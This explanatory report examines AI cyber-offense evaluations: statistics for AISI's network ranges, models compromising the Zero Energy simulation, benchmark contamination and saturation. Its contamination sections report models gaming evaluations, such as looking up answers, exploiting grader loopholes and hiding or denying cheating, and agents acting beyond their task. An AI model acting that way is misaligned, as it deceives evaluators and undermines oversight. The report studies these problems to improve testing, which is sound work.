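Ten runs leave much uncertainty about the improvement from three successes to six, as the wide intervals below show.

| Runs completed | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

A model with a true success rate of *x* succeeds in all 12 runs with probability *x*¹². This probability is 2.5% when *x* is about 74%, and the interval excludes lower rates because they would make 12 successes even less likely. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which three or more would.

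The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap from 26% to 65%. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal, since a direct comparison can find a clear difference even when intervals overlap slightly. Here the direct comparison is also inconclusive, because two equally capable checkpoints with nine successes in 20 runs between them would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, so a real improvement is more likely than the results on The Last Ones alone suggest.

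Evaluators would need about 42 runs per checkpoint to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. At $85 a run, the 84 runs for two checkpoints would cost about $7,000, which is little compared with the cost of building a range. A more expensive model would increase the total, and the runs also take time.

The intervals describe how the same model would perform if it attempted the same range again, so more runs wouldn't show how it would perform on other networks. A model that solves one network every time may fail on the next because that one lacks a weakness it can exploit. To estimate success across companies, evaluators need many different networks, and 100 runs on one range can't replace ten runs on each of ten ranges.

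A success rate per run also understates what a patient attacker could do on an unmonitored network, where they can keep retrying. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five independent runs have an 83% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps much less if the failures share a cause, such as a technique the model doesn't know.

### When partial credit misleads

Most models never complete a range, so they all score zero on a count of full solutions. AISI therefore also counts how many of the 32 steps each run completed and marks certain steps as milestones. These measures show differences between the models that fail, but an average number of steps is easy to misread.

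Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps doesn't describe its typical run. The three successful runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged just under 18. Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16. Most of the six-step lead therefore comes from the runs in which Mythos Preview went all the way. (Picking out its failures makes it look weaker than it is, but the average alone would suggest that its runs usually ended about two thirds of the way through.)

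Steps also differ in difficulty. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. If The Last Ones had ended there, the two models would have looked equal. Designers also decide what counts as a step. If they count finding, testing and using a password as three steps instead of one, a model gets three times as much credit for the same work.

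Scoring by the number of steps completed may penalize a strong model for finding a shortcut. A model that goes straight from step 8 to the goal completes the attack, but it records far fewer steps than a model that follows the path the designers built and gets stuck at step 25. Designers can avoid this by giving full credit to any run that reaches the goal.

The value of an unfinished attack depends on what the attacker wants. After 20 steps, a thief who wants one customer database may already have it, while someone who needs control of the whole network may have gained little. Milestones are therefore more informative than a count of steps if each marks something an attacker could use or sell, such as a working administrator account or a copy of confidential files.

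AISI adds that progress curves can't show whether a stalled model lacked a hacking skill or had trouble sustaining a long plan. Evaluators could test this by starting a fresh run at the point where the model stalled, with accurate notes on everything before it. If the fresh run gets past the obstacle, the length of the attack was probably the problem; if not, the model probably lacks the skill.

### Zero Energy

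The Last Ones is a deliberately vulnerable network, but AISI tried to make its hardest range, Zero Energy, secure. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC did not find a complete route to the goal.

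The network has separate Windows account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated endpoint protection monitors individual machines for malicious activity. The models started with network access and a standard set of security tools, but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, and gave them no further guidance.

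On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the simulation. The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete the simulation in any of its runs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
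|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens. The success rates don't show which of the two Astra models is better, but the newer one took just over a third of the time and cost about 60% less.

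Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between Sol and its successors. If Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally capable, the probability of a split this clean between their results would be 1 in 455, even if Sol had made only three attempts.

According to AISI, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A planted path creates less need for it, because designers usually choose flaws that people already know how to exploit.

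### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

A fault in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network and reach protected internal servers directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review had missed the fault. AISI describes the result as a start from "assumed compromise", testers' term for giving an attacker a position inside the network from the beginning.

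The network's endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, isolated machines or cancelled stolen passwords. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. These included Credential Guard, which makes stored passwords harder to steal. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions.

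Other differences may have made the task harder. The company had no real employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems found in most large networks. It also had no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual for a modern organisation. Cloud services would add defences, but also accounts and settings that an attacker could exploit. Leaving them out makes the result less representative, but it isn't clear whether it made the task easier or harder.

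The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's view that readers should treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That makes sense for the models' ability on this range, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or help from a person could improve their results. But it doesn't apply to attacks on real companies, where a security team or the Windows protections missing from the range could lower the success rate, and nobody has measured by how much.

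The NCSC's Peter Haigh called the result a significant step up. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also cautioned that it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The NCSC advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

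Haigh's statement about real companies relies on both the test and the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many organisations protect their networks. This is a sensible way to use a range result, but most of the evidence about real networks comes from outside the benchmark.

He also expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind the best closed models. AISI's comparison put the lag at four to seven months, but AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026. The forecast therefore depends on the lag staying about the same through a period of unusually fast progress.

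### Tests with active defenders

The endpoint protection in Zero Energy followed fixed rules, whereas an active defender notices and investigates odd activity and changes the network during the attack. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study that compares AI agents with human attackers, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests probably need active defenders now that models have outgrown simpler settings. They concede that these tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

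When a test includes defenders, the score depends on both the model and the defending team. If a model gets past one team in 40% of runs, another team might still stop it every time. An evaluator can make the result easier to interpret by running the same range first without defenders, then with teams of different experience levels, and reporting how long each team took to notice the intrusion.

AI defenders are cheaper than human ones and can repeat the same exercise many times. In 20 experiments from 2026, AI agents imitated five known state-linked hacking groups and attacked two simulated networks, while other AI agents defended the networks with ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten experiments on the company network, but none in the ten on the military network.

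The researchers used two different defender models, but the outcome depended on the network every time, which suggests that the network's design mattered more than the choice between those two defenders. Two networks are too few to show which of their many differences was responsible. The standard of success was also looser than AISI's, since an attacker who takes over two machines may still be far from anything valuable.

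Five groups, two networks and two defender models make 20 combinations, so each got one experiment if the researchers covered them all. Ten compromises in ten experiments is strong evidence about that company network, but a single run per combination can't show whether an agent imitating one group is better than an agent imitating another.

### Paths, access, defenders and size

AISI's two corporate ranges differ in several ways at once, so the difference between their results can't be put down to any one feature.

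| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted path | Yes, 32 steps | No |
| Starting access | Inside the network | Network access without a login, plus a route to internal servers through the router fault |
| Defenders | None, and no defensive tools | Automated protection, no people |
| Size | About 20 machines | A small network without cloud services |

A planted path makes success less impressive, because the designers supplied every weakness the attack needed. Without a planted path, a failure on its own is as hard to interpret as it is on an open target. Sol's failures on Zero Energy became informative only once the Astra models succeeded, which showed that a route existed. Their success doesn't prove that there is also a route through the network AISI meant to build, which would have had a correctly configured router.

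Starting access determines how much of the attack chain a result covers. For example, if a model always succeeds once it is inside a network, but attackers get into only a hypothetical 20% of the companies they try, the whole attack works 20% of the time. Starting inside is realistic for criminals who buy stolen logins, but not for those who have to find their own way in. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, which would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

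When defenders are active, an attacker has to reach its goal before they stop it. A security team that cut off the intruder within five hours of the start would have stopped every GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy before it reached the goal, while a team that first looked at its alerts the next morning might have been too late. The NCSC expects attacks of this kind to be detectable, Diario TI reports, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. On The Last Ones, a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so it has no reason to be careful. With defenders present, it might work more slowly to stay hidden, or faster to finish before they respond.

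A larger network can make an attack harder or easier. It takes longer to explore and has more dead ends, which uses up tokens, but it also has more machines that someone may have misconfigured or neglected. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine independently has a 1% chance of a neglected flaw that lets an intruder in. A network of 20 machines then has at least one such flaw 18% of the time, and a network of 1,000 machines almost always does. In real networks the flaws aren't independent, because one administrator's bad habit can affect hundreds of machines. Evaluators could measure both effects by adding well-maintained machines to one copy of a range and neglected machines to another, then comparing the success rates and the time each run takes.

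## When models already know the answers (contamination)

A model can reach a task's goal without using the skill the task was designed to test. It may have learned the solution in training, recognised a near-copy of an older task, looked up the answer during the run, or found an unintended shortcut. All of these raise the score, but most wouldn't help an attacker facing a new target.

### Four routes to an unearned success

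Solutions get into training data mostly because people publish them. After a hacking competition, players post write-ups that explain each puzzle step by step, and AI developers take much of their training text from the web. Keeping a benchmark's tasks private only partly solves the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, note that designers often build private tests from public material, so the model has trained on the sources even though the test never leaked. They consider this endemic in cybersecurity, where experts usually document a flaw publicly before anyone turns it into a task.

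Near-copies are harder to recognise. Even a new puzzle that has been kept secret may have the same flaw in the same kind of login page as hundreds of older puzzles, and a model can then solve it by following the pattern. Angulo and colleagues suggest changing details that shouldn't matter, such as names and numbers, and comparing the scores on both versions. A clear drop on the changed version is evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on the pattern.

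Models can look up answers when they have web access or when someone has left the answer where they can find it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both problems in its own tests. On Cybench, GPT-5 downloaded an online write-up, searched it for text in the format of the hidden string, and submitted the result. In other runs, agents found a solution string that someone had accidentally included in a configuration file.

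CAISI also found shortcuts. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server hang. Instead it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grading program counted this as a success. The result shows almost nothing about the model's ability to exploit flaws. An unplanned route isn't always a shortcut, though. AISI had not planned the router fault in Zero Energy, but using it presumably took the kind of skill the range was meant to test.

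| Route | Typical sign in the transcript | Typical sign in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in training data | The answer appears without any work, or the model goes straight to the right flaw | Better results on tasks published before training ended |
| Near-copy of a known task | Usually none, because it looks like competent work | A drop when irrelevant details change |
| Look-up during the run | Visits to write-ups, or searches through leftover files | A drop when evaluators cut off the source |
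| Shortcut | Success with no sign of the intended attack | A drop when designers close the loophole |

None of the signs in the scores is conclusive. For instance, older tasks may be easier, and a model without web access also loses documentation it could legitimately use.

### How often it happens

Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's records. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports it in 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, and describes both figures as lower bounds. But averages over many models can hide a problem with a few. All four cases on Cybench came from two of the more capable models, three from GPT-5 and one from o3.

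Attempts to cheat are more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures include both searches for solutions and attacks on systems outside the task. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand and, as far as they know, have caught every successful attempt, so its published scores are not necessarily inflated by the same amount. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the differences between models depend largely on how developers trained them.

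Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because the models often failed to admit it. Their written reasoning didn't always reveal it either. The Decoder reports that in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of its cases. Reviewers therefore have to examine the model's actions step by step.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examines transcripts of 1,435 attempts at capture-the-flag tasks, in which models recovered 1,056 flags (the hidden strings). The share of recovered flags for which the transcripts showed a real exploit ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on the highest-scoring benchmark. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking of the models.

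Some of the remaining flags came not from cheating but from faulty puzzles that let anyone who opens the right file read the flag. The judge models' verdicts can also be wrong. Security researchers who rechecked 92 cases agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit had occurred and 86.7% of the verdicts that one hadn't.

Simpler methods failed to distinguish genuine solutions from unsupported ones. A program that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag marked 28.2% of the genuine solutions and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or just print an exposed flag, depending on what came before it.

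Human reviewers found only nine flags that a model had plainly recalled, less than 1% of the total. Training data may have influenced more of the results, because a model that remembers how to solve a puzzle, but not the flag itself, will run the exploit and get credit for a genuine solution. Reviewers can't detect this kind of memory in transcripts, so evaluators have to look for it by comparing scores.

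### CTFusion's live competitions

The most direct comparison of this kind tested the same models on old puzzles and on puzzles that had no published solutions yet. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered AI agents in five live online hacking competitions in July and August 2025. All the agents shared one team account. Software between them and the contest tracked each agent's progress separately and forwarded only the first correct answer to each puzzle, so that the experiment would barely affect the human teams' rankings.

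The old puzzles were 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, drawn from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They ran three models, each with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each combination had up to three attempts per task, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. The counts below assume 176 live tasks, a total consistent with the published percentages.

| Model and scaffold | Live tasks solved, of 176 | NYU CTF Bench tasks solved, of 180 |
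|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 17 (9.7%) | 35 (19.4%) |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 26 (14.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 9 (5.1%) | 22 (12.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 19 (10.6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 12 (6.8%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 10 (5.7%) | 23 (12.8%) |
| Average | 6.3% | 14.4% |

All six combinations did at least twice as well on the old set. The models are long outdated, so their success rates can't be used to judge current systems, but the gap between the sets is still informative. Lee and colleagues also note that the three models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is only weak evidence that contamination doesn't change rankings, because the models' live totals of 26, 22 and 18 solutions are too close to establish an order.

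Contamination could explain the gap, because all three models finished training after the last of the NYU competitions, when many write-ups were already online. But the live puzzles may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the contests using weights from CTFtime, a website that tracks hacking competitions. The weights averaged 31.6 for the old contests and 39.6 for the live ones, which suggests that the live contests were somewhat harder. These weights reflect participation, results and community votes for a whole contest, so they don't measure how hard each puzzle was for a model. The researchers also couldn't inspect the training data. They call their analysis suggestive, but their conclusion that old benchmarks "inflate success rates" is much firmer.

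The budget may also have widened the gap. About 45% of the failed attempts on the NYU tasks ended because they reached the $3 limit. A model that remembers a solution needs fewer steps, so remembering helps more under a tight limit than it would for an attacker with more money.

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of contamination by telling agents not to use any "pre-trained knowledge" of the task. With this instruction, GPT-4.1 and Gemini solved 35 of a combined 360 tasks, compared with 49 without it. The researchers attribute much of the drop to models no longer reusing known solutions. But an instruction can't stop a model from drawing on what it has memorized, and this one might also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

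Their test of answer look-ups is more convincing. When they gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on the NYU tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 63 cases of copied flags and eight of agents using write-ups. One agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the answer from it. The gain was about 62 extra solutions across the three models, so copying could account for nearly all of it. However, the researchers had told the agents to begin with a web search, and the sample plan in their prompt included researching "techniques and solutions", so the experiment shows how easily an agent can find the answers but not how often it would look for them unprompted.

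### Separating leakage from difficulty

CTFusion did not include a model too old to have seen the public solutions. Such a model would let evaluators estimate how much of the gap comes from difficulty. Suppose an old model finished training before anyone published solutions to a set of tasks, and a new model finished afterwards. Both attempt this public set and a fresh set that neither has seen, without web access. The scores in this example are invented.

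| Model | Public tasks | Fresh tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| New model | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The old model can't have learned the solutions to either set, so its gap of 10 points must come from a difference in difficulty (or chance). If that difference lowers the new model's score by the same 10 points, the new model should score 50% on the public tasks. It scores 70%, which suggests that leakage added 20 points.

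The estimate assumes that the two sets differ in difficulty by the same amount for both models. This can easily be false. Suppose there is no leakage, and each set has 100 tasks at the following levels.

| Level | Public tasks | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35 | 25 |
| Medium | 35 | 15 |
| Hard | 30 | 60 |

If the old model solves exactly the easy tasks, it scores 35% and 25%. If the new model also solves all the medium tasks, it scores 70% and 40%. These are the same results as before, but here the gap grows only because the public set has more medium tasks.

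Evaluators can test the assumption by making the old model stronger without new training data, for example with a larger token budget or a better scaffold. In the example without leakage, an old model that solved half of the medium tasks would score 52.5% and 32.5% on the two sets, so its gap would grow from 10 to 20 points. If the gap stayed near 10 points as the model's scores rose, leakage would be a better explanation for the new model's 30-point gap. Evaluators could also give both sets to people of different skill levels who haven't seen the solutions, and check whether the gap is wider for the experts.

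The estimate also depends slightly on the scale. If difficulty multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor rather than subtracting a fixed number of points, the new model should score about 52% on the public tasks, which lowers the estimated leakage from 20 points to 18. Sampling error matters more. With 100 tasks in each set, the margin of error on the 20-point estimate is roughly 18 points if all the results are independent. Testing both models on the same tasks should reduce that margin somewhat, but a benchmark of 40 tasks is too small for this design.

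Old models also have to remain available. Lee and colleagues could not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their test of the special instruction because Anthropic had already retired it. Their five competitions would otherwise make a good public set, because all three models finished training before the competitions took place, while newer models may have been trained on the write-ups.

### What the remedies cost

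No single remedy deals with all four routes.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld tasks | Experts have to write and maintain every task | The underlying flaw or technique may still be public |
| Live competitions | Staff and software have to be ready on the contest dates | Evaluators get one short opportunity, mostly with puzzles |
| Flaws disclosed after training ended | Hours of work to reproduce each flaw | The next model may have trained on them |
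| Altered tasks | Little, once the software exists | The changes may make the tasks harder |
| Marker strings | Almost nothing | They depend on developers' cooperation |
| No internet access | Little | It removes resources that real attackers use |
| Transcript review | Computing time and expert checks | It can't detect a remembered method |

Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that reproducing one disclosed flaw for CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours of work. A set of 100 would therefore take 500 to 2,400 hours, and evaluators would need to replace it as models with later training data appeared. Live competitions provide new tasks with almost no work from evaluators. CTFtime listed 192 online contests in the first eight months of 2025, and at least 45 used the platform that CTFusion supports. But these contests rarely cover the later stages of an attack, and a model released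 a month after a contest can't take it under the same conditions.

Altered tasks are easy to produce, but their results are hard to interpret. *Capture the Flags* (2026) describes software that rewrites a puzzle's code without removing its flaw. The researchers applied it to 16 puzzles from Cybench and InterCode-CTF and tested 13 model configurations. Renaming parts of the code, or making one other kind of change, had little effect, but combining several kinds of change caused a sharp drop in performance. The drop doesn't prove that the models had relied on memory, because tangled code is also harder to analyse, and the models used their tools much more on those versions.

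A marker string is a unique piece of text that designers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can remove any document containing it from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly seen the files. The method fails when somebody explains a solution on a blog without copying the marker. (FrontierCyber's markers, which detect partial progress, are a different device.)

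Cutting off the internet prevents most look-ups. It also keeps agents from acting against real people and organisations, as agents with open access did in an AISI test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. But it can make a test understate what a model could do for an attacker. CAISI saw agents use the web for legitimate purposes such as installing software and reading documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for cyber tests that lets agents install packages and visit approved sites. Designers also have to remove answers from the test environment. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a known flaw is exploitable in a particular program, deletes the program's version history and keeps the answers outside the agent's environment. Its agents may search the web because experts wrote the answers for the benchmark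 and never published them.

CAISI has several language models read each transcript and rate their confidence that the agent cheated. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that these reviewers also receive the intended solution, because without it they often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts. CAISI now also states its rules more clearly in the task instructions, but AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. Angulo and colleagues warn that transcripts may be unreliable if an agent breaks out of its test environment, because in one such incident in July 2026 the records had been altered.

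The best remedy for shortcuts is usually a better grading program. CVE-Bench's developers have made its grading harder to trick, as ddkang explains in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Withheld tasks stay useful only while few people see them, but results that outsiders can't check deserve less trust. Jackson and colleagues argue that evaluations can properly inform decisions about risk only if their design, scoring and difficulty are clear, and ideally open for others to inspect, compare and improve. For example, without the weights used to set FrontierCyber's difficulty bands, outsiders can't investigate why the Hard band turned out easier than the Medium band.

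Publishing the tasks also helps people find mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that 26 of the 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench needed attention, many because of missing files or addresses that no longer worked. In a private set, only the owner and its chosen reviewers could have found these problems. CAISI gives a similar example from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark whose published transcripts let outsiders assess the effect of a loophole after it was discovered.

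Much of this openness doesn't require publishing the answers. Irregular keeps the tasks in CyScenarioBench private but describes its method. A designer could also publish the scoring rules, the number of tasks at each difficulty level, the reasons for each rating, and a few retired tasks with their solutions. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and giving out solutions only on request. Outsiders still couldn't confirm that the hidden tasks resemble the published ones, so an independent reviewer should see the full set under a confidentiality agreement. This review matters most when the evaluator works closely with the company whose model it tests.

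Private tasks don't stay completely private when an evaluator tests a model through its developer's servers. The developer receives the tasks, and the evaluator has to trust it not to train on them.

Evaluators can disclose the conditions of each run even when they keep other details secret. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Each score needs its own form, even on the same benchmark, because a model may look up answers in one run and not in another. The researchers audited 41 documents and found none that addressed all the types of contamination they distinguish. The two people who classified the documents often disagreed, so the exact findings are uncertain, but disclosure was clearly poor.

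### When prior knowledge counts as a skill

Real attackers also use published flaws, so evaluators shouldn't treat all prior knowledge as cheating. Angulo and colleagues count it as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without using the capability that the evaluator claims to measure. Remembering a published flaw invalidates the result if the claim is that a model can discover unknown flaws, but it is part of the skill if the claim is that the model can break into companies that haven't installed their updates.

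Evaluators can ask whether the information would still be useful outside the test. Knowing about a flaw in a popular web server helps an attacker against every company that still runs the old version. A technique from a write-up may work on similar software, but the flag from a Cybench puzzle is useless anywhere else. CAISI makes a similar distinction in its revised rules for CVE-Bench, which let agents download and study the vulnerable program's source code, as a human researcher would, but forbid them to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it.

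That rule suits a test of whether a model can write an exploit by itself. To estimate what a criminal could do, an evaluator should also run the tasks with everything the criminal could find online, except write-ups of the test itself. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks with public exploit code and 20% without it. Most of its success then depends on published work. The 60% figure is a better guide to the danger for companies with outdated software, but it is a poor measure of marginal risk, because a competent attacker could use the same code without the model.

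The same distinction applies to traces of earlier attacks. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. Evaluators comparing the two models should reset the machines between runs so that the second model doesn't get credit for the first one's work. But a company that has only partly cleaned up after a breach gives a new intruder the same advantage, so evaluators could reasonably include a partly cleaned network as a separate task.

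## When a test no longer separates models (saturation)

A benchmark can also stop separating models because they have become good at it. On a set of 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a model that scores 97.5% has solved one more task than a model that scores 95%. A lucky guess or a lost connection could account for that difference. If the models' true success rates were 95% and 97.5%, evaluators would need about 900 tasks to tell them apart reliably.

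A task that every model solves raises every score equally, so it can't show which model is better. In item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers difficulty from results, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving it. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. Evaluators therefore need about 25 tasks that a model solves 99% of the time to learn as much as they would from one task that it solves half the time.

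When two models attempt the same tasks once each, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails can show a difference. Suppose the older model fails five tasks and the newer one solves every task. If the models were equally good, five differences would all favour the same model 1 time in 16. With six differences, the chance is 1 in 32, which is below the usual 5% limit. A benchmark with fewer than six unsolved tasks can't clearly show that the next model is better, even if that model solves every task. A 40-task benchmark reaches this point when a model solves 35 tasks, or 87.5%. Repeated attempts can still show that one model is more reliable on the same tasks, but not which model would do better on harder ones.

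Saturation can also set in well below 100%. If four of the 40 tasks are broken, no model can score above 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a ceiling on SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 known flaws in browser JavaScript engines. The public grading program could not accurately identify which flaw a model's attack had used, and these errors limited the scores. OpenAI had another AI agent check the results and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

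A perfect score sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that solves 40 of 40 tasks probably has a true success rate above 91% on tasks of the same kind. Its score would be the same whether it could barely solve the hardest of them or could do work ten times as difficult.

### AISI's tests since 2025

AISI divides its self-contained tasks into four levels, and no model could solve the expert-level tasks before April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved most of them.

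| Level | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | about 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | about 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | about 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | 73% | 50 million |

The model probably did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks because it had 20 times the budget. At the end of the month, AISI published results for GPT-5.5. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. This gap is smaller than the gap between the two figures for Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was better.

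By May, AISI's longest tasks no longer separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. AISI expected six of its tasks to take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest to take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

Without the cap, AISI could no longer calculate time horizons. If a model almost never fails, the results don't show at what task length its success rate would fall to 80%. A horizon of 100 hours would fit them about as well as one of 1,000 hours. AISI therefore keeps the cap partly so that models fail often enough for it to estimate their horizons.

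AISI's cyber ranges became saturated just as fast. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* quotes AISI's admission that progress in 2026 exceeded its forecasts, even though it had kept raising them during the year.

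A range that takes five months to build can thus become obsolete within about five months of the previous one becoming obsolete. An evaluator who waits for a test to saturate before building its replacement will have no suitable test when the next model arrives.

### Where the public benchmarks stand

OpenAI has retired two saturated tests that it used to decide whether a model had reached its "High" threshold for cyber capability. One was an internal set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and the other was CVE-Bench, the set of published flaws in real software. In September 2026, the company's automated tests for GPT-6 Astra were four public benchmarks and two internal ones, and did not include Cybench or CyberGym.

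They also do not appear among the results Anthropic highlights. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two tests based on finding or exploiting flaws in existing software. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the new model "meets or exceeds" Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation it reports. A stronger model can at best tie on a saturated test, so this wording is compatible with a large improvement or none.

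The table shows how much room for improvement remained on several current tests after GPT-6 Astra. The ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, and the other figures come from OpenAI's system card. The counts for SRE-Bench are calculated from its percentages.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Unsolved by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
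| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in the V8 engine | 78.5% | 100% | None |
| SRE-Bench: 262 compiled programs to reverse engineer | 180 (68.7%) | 260 (99.2%) | 2 |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets, nearly all with zero-day flaws | 1 (4.5%) | 10 (45.5%) | 12 |
| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real systems | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) | 140 |

When SRE-Bench first appeared in OpenAI's system card, only two of its tasks were still unsolved. Its makers had written all 19 of the underlying programs privately to prevent contamination, but that did not keep the benchmark from saturating.

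The scoring rules contribute to these high scores. A model gets up to four attempts at each SRE-Bench task and five at each ExploitBench flaw, and ExploitBench gives full credit if any attempt runs the attacker's code. A model that succeeds in 60% of its attempts at every flaw would fail all five attempts at a given flaw only about 1% of the time, and would get a perfect score on all 41 flaws about two times in three. If OpenAI also published the share of successful attempts, readers could tell such a model from one that never fails.

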